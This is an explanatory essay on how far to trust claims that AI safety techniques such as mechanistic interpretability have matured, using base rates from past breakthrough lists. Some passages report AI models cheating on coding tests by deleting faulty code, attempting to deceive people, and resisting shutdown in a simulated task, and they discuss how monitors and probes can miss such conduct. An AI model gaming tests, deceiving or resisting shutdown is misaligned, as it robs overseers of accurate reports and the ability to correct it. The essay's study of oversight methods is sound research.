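# How reliable are public declarations that an AI safety technique has matured

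## What a declaration of maturity says and how it can be checked

AI safety techniques are methods for finding out whether an AI system will behave as its makers intend, or for making it do so. Most are young, and the funders, legislators and journalists who have to judge them can rarely run tests themselves. They rely instead on declarations, which are public statements that a technique has broken through, is ready, or will be ready by a stated date. MIT Technology Review made one on January 12, 2026, when it put mechanistic interpretability on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions.

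### The award of January 2026

Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, wrote the entry in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026). Heaven writes that nobody fully understands large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that this makes it hard to know their limits or set guardrails. The entry credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with two advances. In 2024 the company announced a kind of microscope that picked out parts of Claude's internal activity corresponding to recognisable concepts, such as Michael Jordan and the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 it traced whole sequences of these parts from prompt to response. Teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar tools to investigate unexpected behaviour, including apparent attempts to deceive people.

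Heaven also credits chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the working notes that a reasoning model writes during a task. OpenAI used it to catch one of its models cheating on coding tests. But Heaven introduces it as "another new approach", separate from mechanistic interpretability, so the award covers two techniques while its headline names only mechanistic interpretability. Readers can therefore learn very little about mechanistic interpretability from later reports that chain-of-thought monitoring works well.

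The entry ends with the concession that the field is split on how far the methods can go, and that some researchers think the models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully. Heaven's longer feature in the same issue covers these doubts in more detail. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says the hope of fully explaining models has not "gone super well", though Nanda thinks researchers can do plenty of useful things without understanding every detail. Heaven adds that reasoning models, which go through the network many times for a single answer, may produce more detail than the tools can handle.

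The award makes a stronger claim in some places than in others. The list's introduction offers "educated guesses", while the table of contents refers to the biggest changes to people's lives in the year ahead. In its press release, MIT Technology Review (2026) went further and called the ten choices its team's "most informed predictions". In the same release, Amy Nordrum, an executive editor, described them as technologies worth paying attention to, which is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction.

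### The methods behind the award

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the network does its job well. The parameters stay fixed once training ends. Heaven estimates that a printout of a 200-billion-parameter model would roughly cover San Francisco. When the model processes a prompt, it uses the parameters to compute further numbers, called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Interpretability researchers mostly study these activations.

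Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, and a co-author describe a small example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. In late 2024, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. The researchers looked up which positions in the network had been most active and what usually activated them. Some of the strongest usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

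A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers take to stand for one concept. They look for patterns because a network holds more concepts than it has neurons, and a single neuron usually takes part in many of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an early example, a combination of neurons for "God" in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons.

To find features in a large model, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a small number of active features. Suppose a model had only two positions. The concept "bridge" raises the first, "fog" raises the second, and "Golden Gate" raises both equally. Activity of (2, 2) could then mean a bridge and fog together, or the Golden Gate alone. The SAE's training pushes it toward the reading with fewer features, so it reports the Golden Gate. In symbols, training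 makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

h is the model's activity, ĥ is the copy that the SAE rebuilds from its features, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of those features. The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes heavy use of features, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. If the text was about a different bridge on a foggy day, the SAE is wrong. Sparsity is an assumption about how models store concepts.

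SAEs are trained without labelled concepts. People or other AI systems label each feature afterwards based on the texts that activate it, and the label may fit badly. Aaron Scher, commenting on Anthropic's 2024 results, looked at a feature labelled as the danger of an advanced AI escaping control and found closely related passages that barely activated it, so an alarm built on that feature would miss cases. A better test of a label is to change the feature's activation and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even identified itself as the bridge.

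A linear probe is a much simpler classifier that reads one property, such as deception, from a model's activity. Researchers might record the activity behind a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, then fit a weight to each number in the activity so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. With weights of 1 and −2, activity of (3, 1) scores 3 − 2 = 1, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags the answer as deceptive. A probe needs labelled examples and detects only the property it was trained on. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he was a convert to probes and called them simple and boring but effective.

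These tools fall well short of the field's stated ambition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines that ambition as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the plain-language outline of a program. A year before the award, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out what remained unsolved. Its authors include Nanda and Anthropic's Joshua Batson, the two researchers on whom Heaven's feature relies most for its account of the field.

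### Four kinds of declaration

Editors give an award like the one in January 2026 to a technique they judge important. Their choice may be right even if the technique never becomes dependable, because a technique can change a field by attracting people and money. An award is therefore weak evidence that a technique is ready, and the judgement behind it is almost impossible to refute.

When a laboratory announces an experimental result, the report is usually accurate, but problems arise from what readers infer from it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, tried to make these inferences specific before Anthropic's next SAE paper came out. On May 5, 2024, Casper published a list of ten things the paper might do, with a probability for each. On May 21, in *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) checked the paper against the list and found that it had done three. Casper's scoring rule gave 1 − p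 points for each thing the paper did and −p for each thing it did not, where p was the assigned probability. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities, so the score of −0.74 means that Casper had expected the paper to do about 3.7 of the ten.

Casper was judging his own forecasts, which is a weakness, but the list made a distinction that the publicity had obscured. Anthropic had shown that SAEs find interpretable features in a large model, but not that they find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods do. When another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked whether steering the model with features should count as a practical task, Casper replied that the researchers had picked the demonstrations themselves and had not compared them with any other method.

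A promise with a date is far easier to check. For example, the same list of ten technologies includes commercial space stations, and the Californian company Vast planned to launch its Haven-1 station in May 2026. Readers can check whether the station launched that month. Promises about AI safety techniques rarely name an event that is as easy to verify.

The strongest declaration is that a problem is already solved. Such a claim can be checked now. It can also do harm immediately, because people would naturally use it to persuade others to stop worrying.

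### The "black box" statement of 2023

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made a declaration of this last kind in written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into large language models, held by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The firm noted that advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that this was the conventional wisdom about neural networks for decades. The firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, but it named no advance, model or test in that passage.

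The sentence was important to the firm's case against regulation, which Martin Casado, a general partner, laid out for a United States Senate forum on December 6, 2023. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) argues that open code is safe because thousands or millions of people can read each line and find the flaws. That argument does not carry over to AI models, because developers release mostly parameters, which nobody can read as one reads code. The firm addressed this difficulty by claiming that industry had "now solved this problem".

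The firm also made the claim in a letter to President Biden. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The three submissions to two governments shared a text, so they are best counted as one claim. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, though addressed to British readers, contains a sentence about the importance of "America's AI leadership" that also appears in Casado's statement.

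Researchers who worked on the problem rejected the statement. Nanda said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on SAEs, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people do not understand how neural networks work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Senate contrary testimony for the same forum where Casado spoke. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) described mechanistic interpretability as "a very difficult problem", though one that Anthropic was optimistic about.

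Carmack and Casado, two of those responsible, later admitted that the statement was false. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread the letter and did not care much about the issue. Casado made his admission when pressed. Writing well after these admissions, Yudkowsky knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Yudkowsky is partisan in this dispute, but the admissions came from people on the other side.

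It is less clear whether the laboratories shared the blame. Casper argued that they did, because Anthropic and its staff promoted each interpretability paper as groundbreaking, and this seemed to have led to the claim that the problem was solved. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic's team had always said plainly that much remained to be done, and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Nanda agreed, accusing the firm of "bald faced lies to major governments". Casper conceded that these points were basically fair, but still thought that phrases such as "interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception.

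The dates weaken Casper's example, because Anthropic published that phrase in May 2024, months after the firm had written to Biden and the Senate. Anthropic's main SAE result in 2023 was on a small one-layer network, which no careful reader could have mistaken for an explanation of commercial models. Casper's general worry still holds, since legislators see the headline and seldom read the list of limitations. Other commenters, including Ryan Greenblatt, thought that people outside Anthropic had systematically overrated the team's work.

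### Maturity and the readiness scale

Words such as "breakthrough" and "solved" are too vague to show how far a technique has developed. Engineers measure this with the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that NASA first used to decide which inventions to trust on a spacecraft. At level 1, someone has observed a basic principle. Level 3 requires an experimental proof of concept, and level 4 requires a component that works in the laboratory. By level 6, a prototype has worked in a realistic setting, and by level 7, it has worked in the setting where it will be used. At level 9, the finished system has been shown to work in operation.

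On this scale, the Golden Gate demonstration belongs at about level 3 or 4 as a way of controlling a model. Anthropic showed it could find a feature and turn it up, which falls short of removing a dangerous behaviour from a product. Chain-of-thought monitoring ranked higher by the time of the award. OpenAI already had a second model reading its reasoning models' chains of thought during training and testing. This monitor caught a model that sometimes deleted the faulty code when told to fix a bug, and the researchers changed the training setup to make such cheating harder.

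The scale doesn't cover everything that maturity requires. A technique can reach level 9 inside the company that invented it, yet be very expensive and work less well than a cheaper alternative. A mature technique does a specific job reliably, outside the group that invented it, at an acceptable cost. A technique may also stop working when AI developers replace their models, which they do every few months. Spacecraft engineers face this problem less often, since a valve that worked in orbit last year will probably work there next year. Heaven reports that future training may make a model's notes unreadable to people, in which case a monitoring method could drop to a lower level even though nobody had made a mistake.

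### Turning the award into a claim that could fail

A loose declaration of maturity becomes checkable once five things are specified: the job the technique will do, the models it will work on, the baseline it will be compared with (the simplest or cheapest existing method for the same job), the deadline, and who will judge. The table applies these criteria to the 2026 award. The right-hand column gives one possible set of answers, and stricter or looser ones would work as well, provided someone fixes them in advance.

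| Question | As printed in the award | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What job? | Giving researchers "a glimpse" of how models work | Finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour well enough to correct it |
| Which models? | Large language models, with Claude as the example | Leading models on public sale, reasoning models included |
| What baseline? | None | Reading the model's notes, rewording the prompt, or using a linear probe |
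| By when? | "Now", on a list about the year ahead | January 12, 2027 |
| Judged by whom? | Nobody; the entry credits Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia | A team outside those four, on cases of its own choosing |

The printed claim was true on the day it appeared, since researchers had already had the glimpse it described. Heaven never made the stricter claim, so if it proved false, the person mistaken would be a funder who had read "breakthrough" as "ready". How well the award has held up since January depends mostly on what developers now use on their own models.

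The baseline is the easiest of the five to forget. Heaven's feature describes how Nanda and colleagues used several interpretability tools to investigate claims that Google's Gemini model had stopped people from turning it off in a simulated task. They concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it explicitly that allowing the shutdown came before finishing the task, it complied. The investigation succeeded, but anyone could have tried the clearer instruction without looking inside the model. Showing how much the tools contributed would require comparing the two approaches.

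### Base rates and reference classes

A claim that can be proved wrong can be compared with the base rate, which is the share of similar past claims that came true. If 12 of 40 earlier announcements came true on time, the base rate is 30 percent. That is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next one will come true on time, before anyone looks at its details.

An interview in the magazine's breakthrough issue illustrates how such a check can go wrong. Al Jean, the longest-serving showrunner of *The Simpsons*, discusses the cartoon's reputation for predicting the future, which fans say it has done between 17 and 55 times. Jean calls this cherry-picking from 35 years of material and asks how many of the show's jokes did not come true. Without that number there is no base rate. And when people can disagree by a factor of three over what counts as a hit, the result depends largely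 on who does the scoring.

A base rate is taken from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and choosing that set calls for judgement. Kaplan told the Senate that almost everyone who has called their own work one of history's biggest developments "has been wrong", but then argued that AI might be an exception because measured trends in computing power and performance pointed that way. It is legitimate to start with an estimate from the reference class and adjust it for specific evidence, as long as that evidence is better than what the earlier enthusiasts had.

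The 2026 award could be compared with several classes of cases, each with a flaw. Past awards for interpretability would be the closest match, but there are too few to draw conclusions from. Announced AI safety techniques make a larger class, but most are too recent to have a settled outcome. All emerging technologies together give plenty of cases, but they group a method for reading neural networks with batteries and gene therapies. MIT Technology Review's earlier lists mix fields just as badly, but the same magazine chose the entries for much the same purpose, and many of the old entries have had time to succeed or fail because the 2026 list belongs to the series' 25th year.

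## Breakthrough lists scored years later

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), Jeffrey Funk looked up sales, in most cases for 2015, of the 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review's editors chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Funk used sales as the test because the editors had promised technologies that would "soon have a profound impact on the economy".

### Sales of 40 listed technologies

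Funk searched online for summaries of market research reports and tried to use past sales rather than projections. When the magazine's term for a technology turned up too little, he tried a more common one, searching for "big data" instead of "data mining" and "smart grid" instead of "power grid control". When a definition was uncertain, he either used the larger market or left the technology out. The table shows how many entries from each list reached each level of sales.

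| List | Over $10 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | Under $1 billion | Too vague to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2003 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2004 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| All 40 | 4 | 8 | 21 | 7 |

Data mining had the highest sales, at more than $100 billion. Power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage each had between $10 billion and $50 billion. Fourteen technologies, including injectable tissue engineering and universal memory, had sales below $100 million. Funk's text gives different numbers in places, and in one passage he counts only one technology above $10 billion. His table of market sizes is the better source for these counts because it names every technology in each band, so anyone can check them.

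Four of the 40 succeeded, or 10 percent. With only 40 cases, luck could have changed that rate a lot. The 95 percent interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 4 to 23 percent. At the lower threshold of $1 billion, 12 of the 40 succeeded, or 30 percent, with an interval of 18 to 45 percent.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the 40 picks as independent. MIT Technology Review wrote in the early 2000s that nanotechnology had progressed faster than "even its most rash advocates imagined". In the same period its editors picked nanowires, quantum wires, nano solar cells and nanoprint lithography, all of which ended below $100 million.

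Leaving out the seven vague entries raises the rates to 4 of 33 (12 percent) and 12 of 33 (36 percent). The seven include "enviromatics" and "untangling code", for which Funk could find no market. He counts the vagueness against the editors because a good forecast should name something definite. The rates for all 40 entries are a better guide to how much to trust the next label, because that label may be vague too.

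### Precision and recall

The 10 percent is the label's precision, which is the share of labelled technologies that succeeded. Recall is the share of all successful technologies that received the label. As formulas:

precision = labelled successes ÷ all labelled technologies = 4 ÷ 40 = 10 percent

recall = labelled successes ÷ all successes = 4 ÷ (4 + missed successes)

Precision matters to a funder who reads that a technique is a breakthrough, while recall matters to one who uses the lists to find work to fund, because it measures how many breakthroughs they leave out.

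Funk found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion in sales by 2015 but appeared on none of the magazine's lists. Smartphones had reached $400 billion, cloud computing $175 billion, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections) $130 billion and tablet computers $60 billion. Social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable computing each had between about $14 billion and $24 billion. The editors' closest picks to smartphones were cell-phone viruses in 2005 and ultra-private smartphones in 2014.

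With eight misses, recall is 4 ÷ 12, or 33 percent. This is an upper limit, because Funk gathered the eight from the business press and says they are not a complete list. With 20 misses, recall would be 4 ÷ 24, or 17 percent. To get the actual figure, someone would have to list every technology that passed $10 billion in those years, without looking at the magazine, and then check which ones the editors had named.

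Even the ceiling depends on how one sorts the cases. Funk counts cloud computing as a miss but cloud storage, under the name "distributed storage," as a success. The editors also picked grid computing, a forerunner of the cloud, in 2003. Moving cloud computing to the successes would raise the ceiling to 5 ÷ 12, or 42 percent.

The 10 percent precision shows how often the label came true by this measure, but not how much the editors' judgement contributed, because Funk had no comparison group of unlisted technologies. If 1 percent of all the emerging technologies of 2001 to 2005 went on to pass $10 billion, the editors did ten times better than chance, but if 10 percent did, readers could have done as well by picking at random. The eight missed technologies can't settle this, because Funk selected them for having succeeded.

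### What the sales figures leave out

Sales are a poor measure for some entries. Cell-phone viruses are a danger rather than a product, so low sales don't show that the editors' warning was wrong. Universal translation, from the 2004 list, was dropped as too vague, yet most smartphones can now run free translation software. Magnetic-resonance force microscopy is a laboratory technique with few possible buyers. Sales would also be a poor measure for an AI safety technique, which a developer may use every day without selling it.

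Funk anticipated part of this objection. He argues that if a technology had mattered indirectly, his searches should have turned up articles about its influence, and they did not. He also argues that if the editors had meant breakthrough science, they should have said so instead of promising an impact on the economy. This is a fair answer on the magazine's wording, but the same sentence also promised changes to "how we live and work", which money only partly measures.

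The count is too generous in another respect. Two of the four big successes, data mining and biometrics, came from the 2001 list, and *Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried, 2000), a CNET news report on that list, described both as already in fairly wide use. When Funk looked for missed technologies, he excluded any that were already growing when the editors made their choices, reasoning that their success was hardly in doubt. If he had applied the same rule to the successes, both would arguably have dropped out, leaving 2 of 38, or about 5 percent.

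Funk blames the low score mainly on the people the editors consulted. Each entry named leading university researchers, who tend to favour technologies that grow out of new science. Many picks, such as glycomics and metabolomics, sound like academic fields, while the missed successes are mostly things that people buy. The four big successes and the eight misses all depended on chips, memory or internet connections that were rapidly improving and getting cheaper. He suggests that forecasters watch those trends instead. A later review judged more than 40 percent of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts successful, and Funk notes that their forecasts did best where the underlying technology was improving fast. His explanation is plausible, but he drew it largely from the cases it is meant to explain and leaves testing it to future research.

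### How long to wait

When Funk counted, six of the ten technologies from 2001 had passed $1 billion, compared with none of the ten from 2005. The older entries had four more years to grow, which may explain part of the difference. Age can't explain all of it, since the 2004 list did better than the 2003 list.

Natural-language processing shows how much the cut-off date can matter. Its sales in 2015 were between $1 billion and $5 billion, in the same band as digital rights management. According to Fried, researchers in 2000 were hoping for machines that could hold extended conversations in the language and tone people normally use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, almost 22 years after the magazine's list, fits that description well. By mid-2025, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of more than $10 billion a year, so the entry would now count as one of the big successes.

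Silicon photonics, which uses silicon chips to send data as light, is harder to rescore because the result depends on which sales are counted. The editors picked it in 2005, and Funk put its sales between $100 million and $1 billion. Intel began shipping silicon photonics parts to data centres in volume in 2016, just after his figures end. Complete modules that contain these chips now sell for billions of dollars a year, which would move the entry into the range above $1 billion, but the bare chips bring in far less.

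Those two changes would raise the totals to 5 of 40 above $10 billion (12.5 percent) and 13 of 40 above $1 billion (32.5 percent). But both technologies were already known to have done well, so a fair update would require checking all 40 again. Seven other entries were between $1 billion and $10 billion in 2015. If all seven have since passed $10 billion, the success rate at that level is 12 of 40, or 30 percent. It could be higher only if some technology had risen from below $1 billion to above $10 billion.

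Funk replies to the argument for waiting longer by saying that a horizon beyond 10 to 15 years is of little use. People read forecasts to decide what to fund and study, and most of them can't plan that far ahead. He adds that forecasters who can't get the near future right are unlikely to do better with the distant one. Natural-language processing is a counterexample to this second point, since the editors were right about where the technology would end up but badly wrong about when. His first point is much stronger, because a funder who backed the field in 2001 with a ten-year budget would have run out of money more than a decade before ChatGPT.

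The editors had a shorter period in mind. David Rotman, then the magazine's deputy editor, told Fried that they were looking for things that "over the next five years would begin to have a major impact", which gave the 2001 list until about the end of 2005. Ten years later, Funk still found only six of the ten above $1 billion and two above $10 billion. Unless a market had grown and then shrunk, no more than six can have passed $1 billion within the five years, and no more than two can have passed $10 billion.

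### Entries with a stated date

Later lists gave an expected waiting time for each technology, so readers can check whether it arrived on schedule as well as whether it succeeded. Electronics360's *10 Technologies Poised to Change the Future* (2017) reproduces the dates from the 2017 list. Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants, does the same for the two entries on the 2021 list that had not yet arrived. The table covers the eight entries from these two lists that were still in the future when the editors chose them.

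An entry was on time if the technology the magazine described was working outside the laboratory for ordinary users or customers by the last date in the entry's range. For the 2017 entries, the descriptions are the one-sentence summaries in MIT Technology Review's (2017) press release. An entry is scored only once its last date has passed.

| Entry and list | Stated wait | Last date | State of the technology | On time? |
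|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (2017) | 1 to 2 years | February 2019 | Facebook was using it to choose which notifications to send | Yes |
| Practical quantum computers (2017) | 4 to 5 years | February 2022 | Customers could rent machines, but errors ruled out most useful work | No |
| The cell atlas (2017) | 5 years | February 2022 | Researchers had catalogued many tissues, but not every cell type in the body | No |
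| Data trusts (2021) | 2 to 3 years | Early 2024 | A few groups had run pilot projects | No |
| Lithium-metal car batteries (2021) | 4 years | End of 2025 | QuantumScape, a leading developer, was still supplying samples to carmakers | No |
| Self-driving trucks (2017) | 5 to 10 years | February 2027 | Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Hot solar cells (2017) | 10 to 12 years | February 2029 | Still in development | Not yet due |
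| Reversing paralysis (2017) | 10 to 15 years | February 2032 | Still in trials | Not yet due |

Of the five entries that have fallen due, one (20 percent) was on time. With so few cases, the interval runs from about 4 to 62 percent, so the result rules out little except near-perfect punctuality. Self-driving trucks will probably be a second success. China Daily's *Top 10 breakthrough technologies in 2017* (2017) gives them the same range of 5 to 10 years, and Aurora's service began in the ninth year. Counting them now would make the score 2 of 6, but that would be unfair unless the solar cells and the paralysis treatment could also be counted as failures before their deadlines.

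Reinforcement learning counts as the one success only on a lenient reading. The press release described it as an approach that gets computers to learn "through trial and reward", and Facebook's system learned that way. But in *The Thinking Behind the 10 Breakthrough Technologies*, MIT Technology Review (2017) said the method could speed the development of self-driving cars and of robots that reliably grasp objects. Neither was in ordinary use by early 2019, so a stricter scorer would put the total at zero out of five.

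The article for the quantum entry, MIT Technology Review's *Practical Quantum Computers* (2017), contained more exact forecasts. Hartmut Neven, who led Google's quantum computing work, expected a system of 49 qubits, the basic units of quantum information, in as little as a year. Google announced a 72-qubit chip in March 2018, so his forecast was almost exactly right. The article also included a forecast that machines with roughly 30 to 100 stable qubits, enough to have commercial value, would go on sale within two to five years. Machines did appear, but their qubits were too unstable for commercial use. Google could plan the size of its next chip, but making it commercially useful depended on a problem that nobody had yet solved.

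According to the same article, the editors had considered quantum computing every year and decided "not yet" each time before choosing it. A few weeks earlier, the investor Michael Mullany had been less hopeful. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes him as saying that forecasters in 2000 had placed quantum computing more than a decade away, and that it was probably still that far off.

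The other four entries on the 2017 list were dated "Now", and all of them already existed in some form. Hackers had used networks of hijacked household devices to knock websites offline, Chinese companies were accepting payment by face recognition, and shops sold cameras that took 360-degree pictures. The boldest entry was gene therapy, where MIT Technology Review wrote that the first treatments were on track for US approval and named Spark Therapeutics first among the companies involved. US regulators approved Spark's treatment for an inherited form of blindness in December 2017.

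The label "Now" became more common in later lists, rising from four entries in 2017 to eight in 2021. Strategic Finance described the 2021 list as more explanation than forecast. A technology can be available when it is listed and still fail at its purpose, as one of the eight, digital contact tracing, did. It used phone signals to warn people that they had been near someone with COVID-19. The software worked, but there was too little testing, health services did not connect their systems across borders, and many people did not trust it with their data. The editors admitted in the entry itself that it had not lived up to the hype.

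### How the editors and their critics explain the failures

"We're sometimes wrong," MIT Technology Review wrote in 2017, citing Social TV, a predicted merger of social media and broadcasting. More often, it said, its editors had been too early, as with sequencing patients' tumours to choose their drugs, which was less practical when sequencing cost more. Natural-language processing fits this description well. But an editor can describe almost any failure as too early if nobody has set a date by which the technology must succeed.

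The same article praised Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from high-altitude balloons, as an ambitious solution. Google shut the project down in 2021.

That year Rotman looked back at the 2001 list, for which he had given the five-year horizon. Strategic Finance summarises his four lessons: progress is often slow, it sometimes takes a crisis, people should be careful what they wish for, and the direction of progress matters. Brain-machine interfaces, for example, had made only modest gains in twenty years. Biometrics had succeeded but created privacy problems. Data mining had come to dominate business, but Rotman thought it had failed during the pandemic, when health authorities did not know how to collect the data they needed.

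3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, another summary of the magazine's review, is blunter about some of the same entries. It calls brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors a bust and says data mining and natural-language processing had thrived. Funk's sales figures are consistent with both failures, but in 2015 they gave little sign that natural-language processing would become so important.

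The World Economic Forum, which publishes a similar list each year, has also reviewed its own record. Kate Whiting's *Emerging technologies* covers nine technologies, one from each list between 2012 and 2020. Genomic vaccines, listed in 2017, had the best result, coming into use against COVID-19 three years later. Self-healing concrete, listed in 2013, was still proving difficult eight years later. The review offers good examples but doesn't establish a success rate, because the Forum chose the nine from about 90 technologies and much of the assessment comes from people working on them.

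Fábio Duarte, who teaches at MIT, made a more systematic effort to learn from the failures by running a course there with James Scott on the magazine's past choices. The magazine published the resulting article on January 12, 2026, the same day as the award to mechanistic interpretability. *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP), links to the article.

An earlier essay from the same project, *techno-optimism and the flop* (Duarte and Zhang, 2025), lists several failures, including phones with 3D interfaces (2010), a material for instantly closing wounds (2007) and cars that communicate with one another (2015). The essay gives no total, so its list can't supply a base rate, and neither could a list of successes. Duarte and Zhang mainly ask the magazine to score itself. They don't want the editors to become cautious, because a list with no failures would contain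 only safe choices.

Duarte and Zhang also propose that the editors state each technology's practical goal, because the verdict can depend on it. Project Loon failed, but Starlink's satellites have since brought the internet to many of the places Loon was meant to reach. A funder who wanted to connect remote villages would call the decade a success even if an investor in balloons would not. Stating the goal also makes it easier to see which rival methods might achieve it first. The award to mechanistic interpretability left that open because it named no baseline.

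### Gartner's hype cycles

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published another kind of list, the "hype cycle", a curve on which its analysts place new technologies each year. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover slowly as people learn to use the technology. Mullany, a partner at Icon Ventures, looked for a study of how these charts had held up, found none and did one himself. Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." Mullany's article, which appears in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), starts from the first chart. Some of its technologies had become so common that people no longer noticed them, some had disappeared, and others, such as speech recognition, took decades longer than expected.

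Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the curve. David Gerard, a critic of blockchain companies, quotes Mullany's explanation that people remember old predictions as better than they were, and remember the technologies that survived because they still see them every day. Gerard complains that promoters of failing products use the curve to argue that a slump proves success is coming. He points out that in the trough there is, by definition, no evidence yet that the technology will recover.

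The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2025) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. By its estimate, perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

The first figure measures how many technologies followed the cycle, so it should not be read as a 20 percent success rate. Cloud computing and solar power succeeded but count as exceptions because they became widespread without a collapse. The second figure is closer to what a funder needs, since it suggests that a technology whose reputation has already slumped has about a 40 percent chance of coming back. Both figures are rough, because the data record how Gartner's analysts judged the mood each year, and a technology may leave the chart because it failed or because it became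 ordinary. Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle and that some fall off along the way.

### Scientific American's list and its editor's defence

In Gizmodo, Sarah Zhang reviewed the science and technology entries in the December 2005 Scientific American 50 about ten years after the list appeared. Zhang found that two of the list's 16 medical discoveries had led to a drug or a hospital procedure. That rate of 12.5 percent (with an interval of roughly 3 to 36 percent) is close to Funk's 10 percent, although the test was quite different.

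The discoveries failed in different ways. The top entry, a South Korean team's patient-matched stem cells, was a fraud. A vaccine patch did well in early trials but failed in later ones. Other entries were still in the laboratory, and some worked but had found few buyers. The editors also missed the 2005 paper that led to optogenetics, a way of controlling brain cells with light. Zhang thought the paper might be the most important in neuroscience that decade.

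In solar energy, too, progress toward the goal came from a method that wasn't on the list. None of the four new solar technologies listed had reached the market, but the price of ordinary panels had dropped sharply.

John Rennie, who had edited the list, objected in *Scientific American's predictions weren't predictions (but they were wrong anyway)* that it had never contained predictions. He defines a prediction as a specific claim that can turn out to be false. The list, he explains, honoured people and organisations for leadership in current trends, and trends come and go. He calls it "a kind of encouragement for work that seemed promising and desirable" and says its editors would never have claimed that most of the trends would continue.

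Rennie still considered Zhang's review fair. He conceded that readers could easily mistake such cheerful coverage for prediction, and that the editors would have praised their own foresight if everything had come true. The second concession weakens his case, because editors who would have taken credit for the successes should also accept responsibility for the failures.

Rennie's defence is harder to make for MIT Technology Review. The magazine called its early choices the "educated predictions of our editors" and still promotes the list as breakthroughs that will "truly change how we live and work". It also made a specific claim that could turn out to be false when it printed "4 to 5 years" beside quantum computers. The defence suits the entries marked "Now" much better, including the 2026 entry on mechanistic interpretability, because the editors did not predict a specific future event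 in those entries.

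## Follow-up studies of promising results in medicine and engineering

Funk counted every technology on the lists he scored, including the failures, but one magazine's editors had decided what went on those lists. In a cohort study, researchers instead write down a selection rule, find every promising claim from a fixed period that fits it, and only then look up what became of each one. Claims that led nowhere stay in the count even if everyone has forgotten them. The researchers can also compare the claims that succeeded with the ones that didn't, looking for differences someone could have noticed at the start.

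### Promises in leading science journals

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for the years 1979 to 1983. They found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, then checked how far each idea had progressed by October 2002. One milestone was a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a patient gets the new treatment or the alternative.

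| Furthest stage by October 2002 | Articles | Share of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No published randomised trial | 74 | 73% |
| Randomised trial, but no favourable result | 8 | 8% |
| Favourable trial, but no licence | 14 | 14% |
| Licensed, but not in wide use | 4 | 4% |
| Licensed and in wide use | 1 | 1% |

Five of the 101 promises (5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 11 percent) led to a licensed treatment. This is half the 10 percent rate Funk found for magazine picks, but the two tests differ too much for the comparison to mean much.

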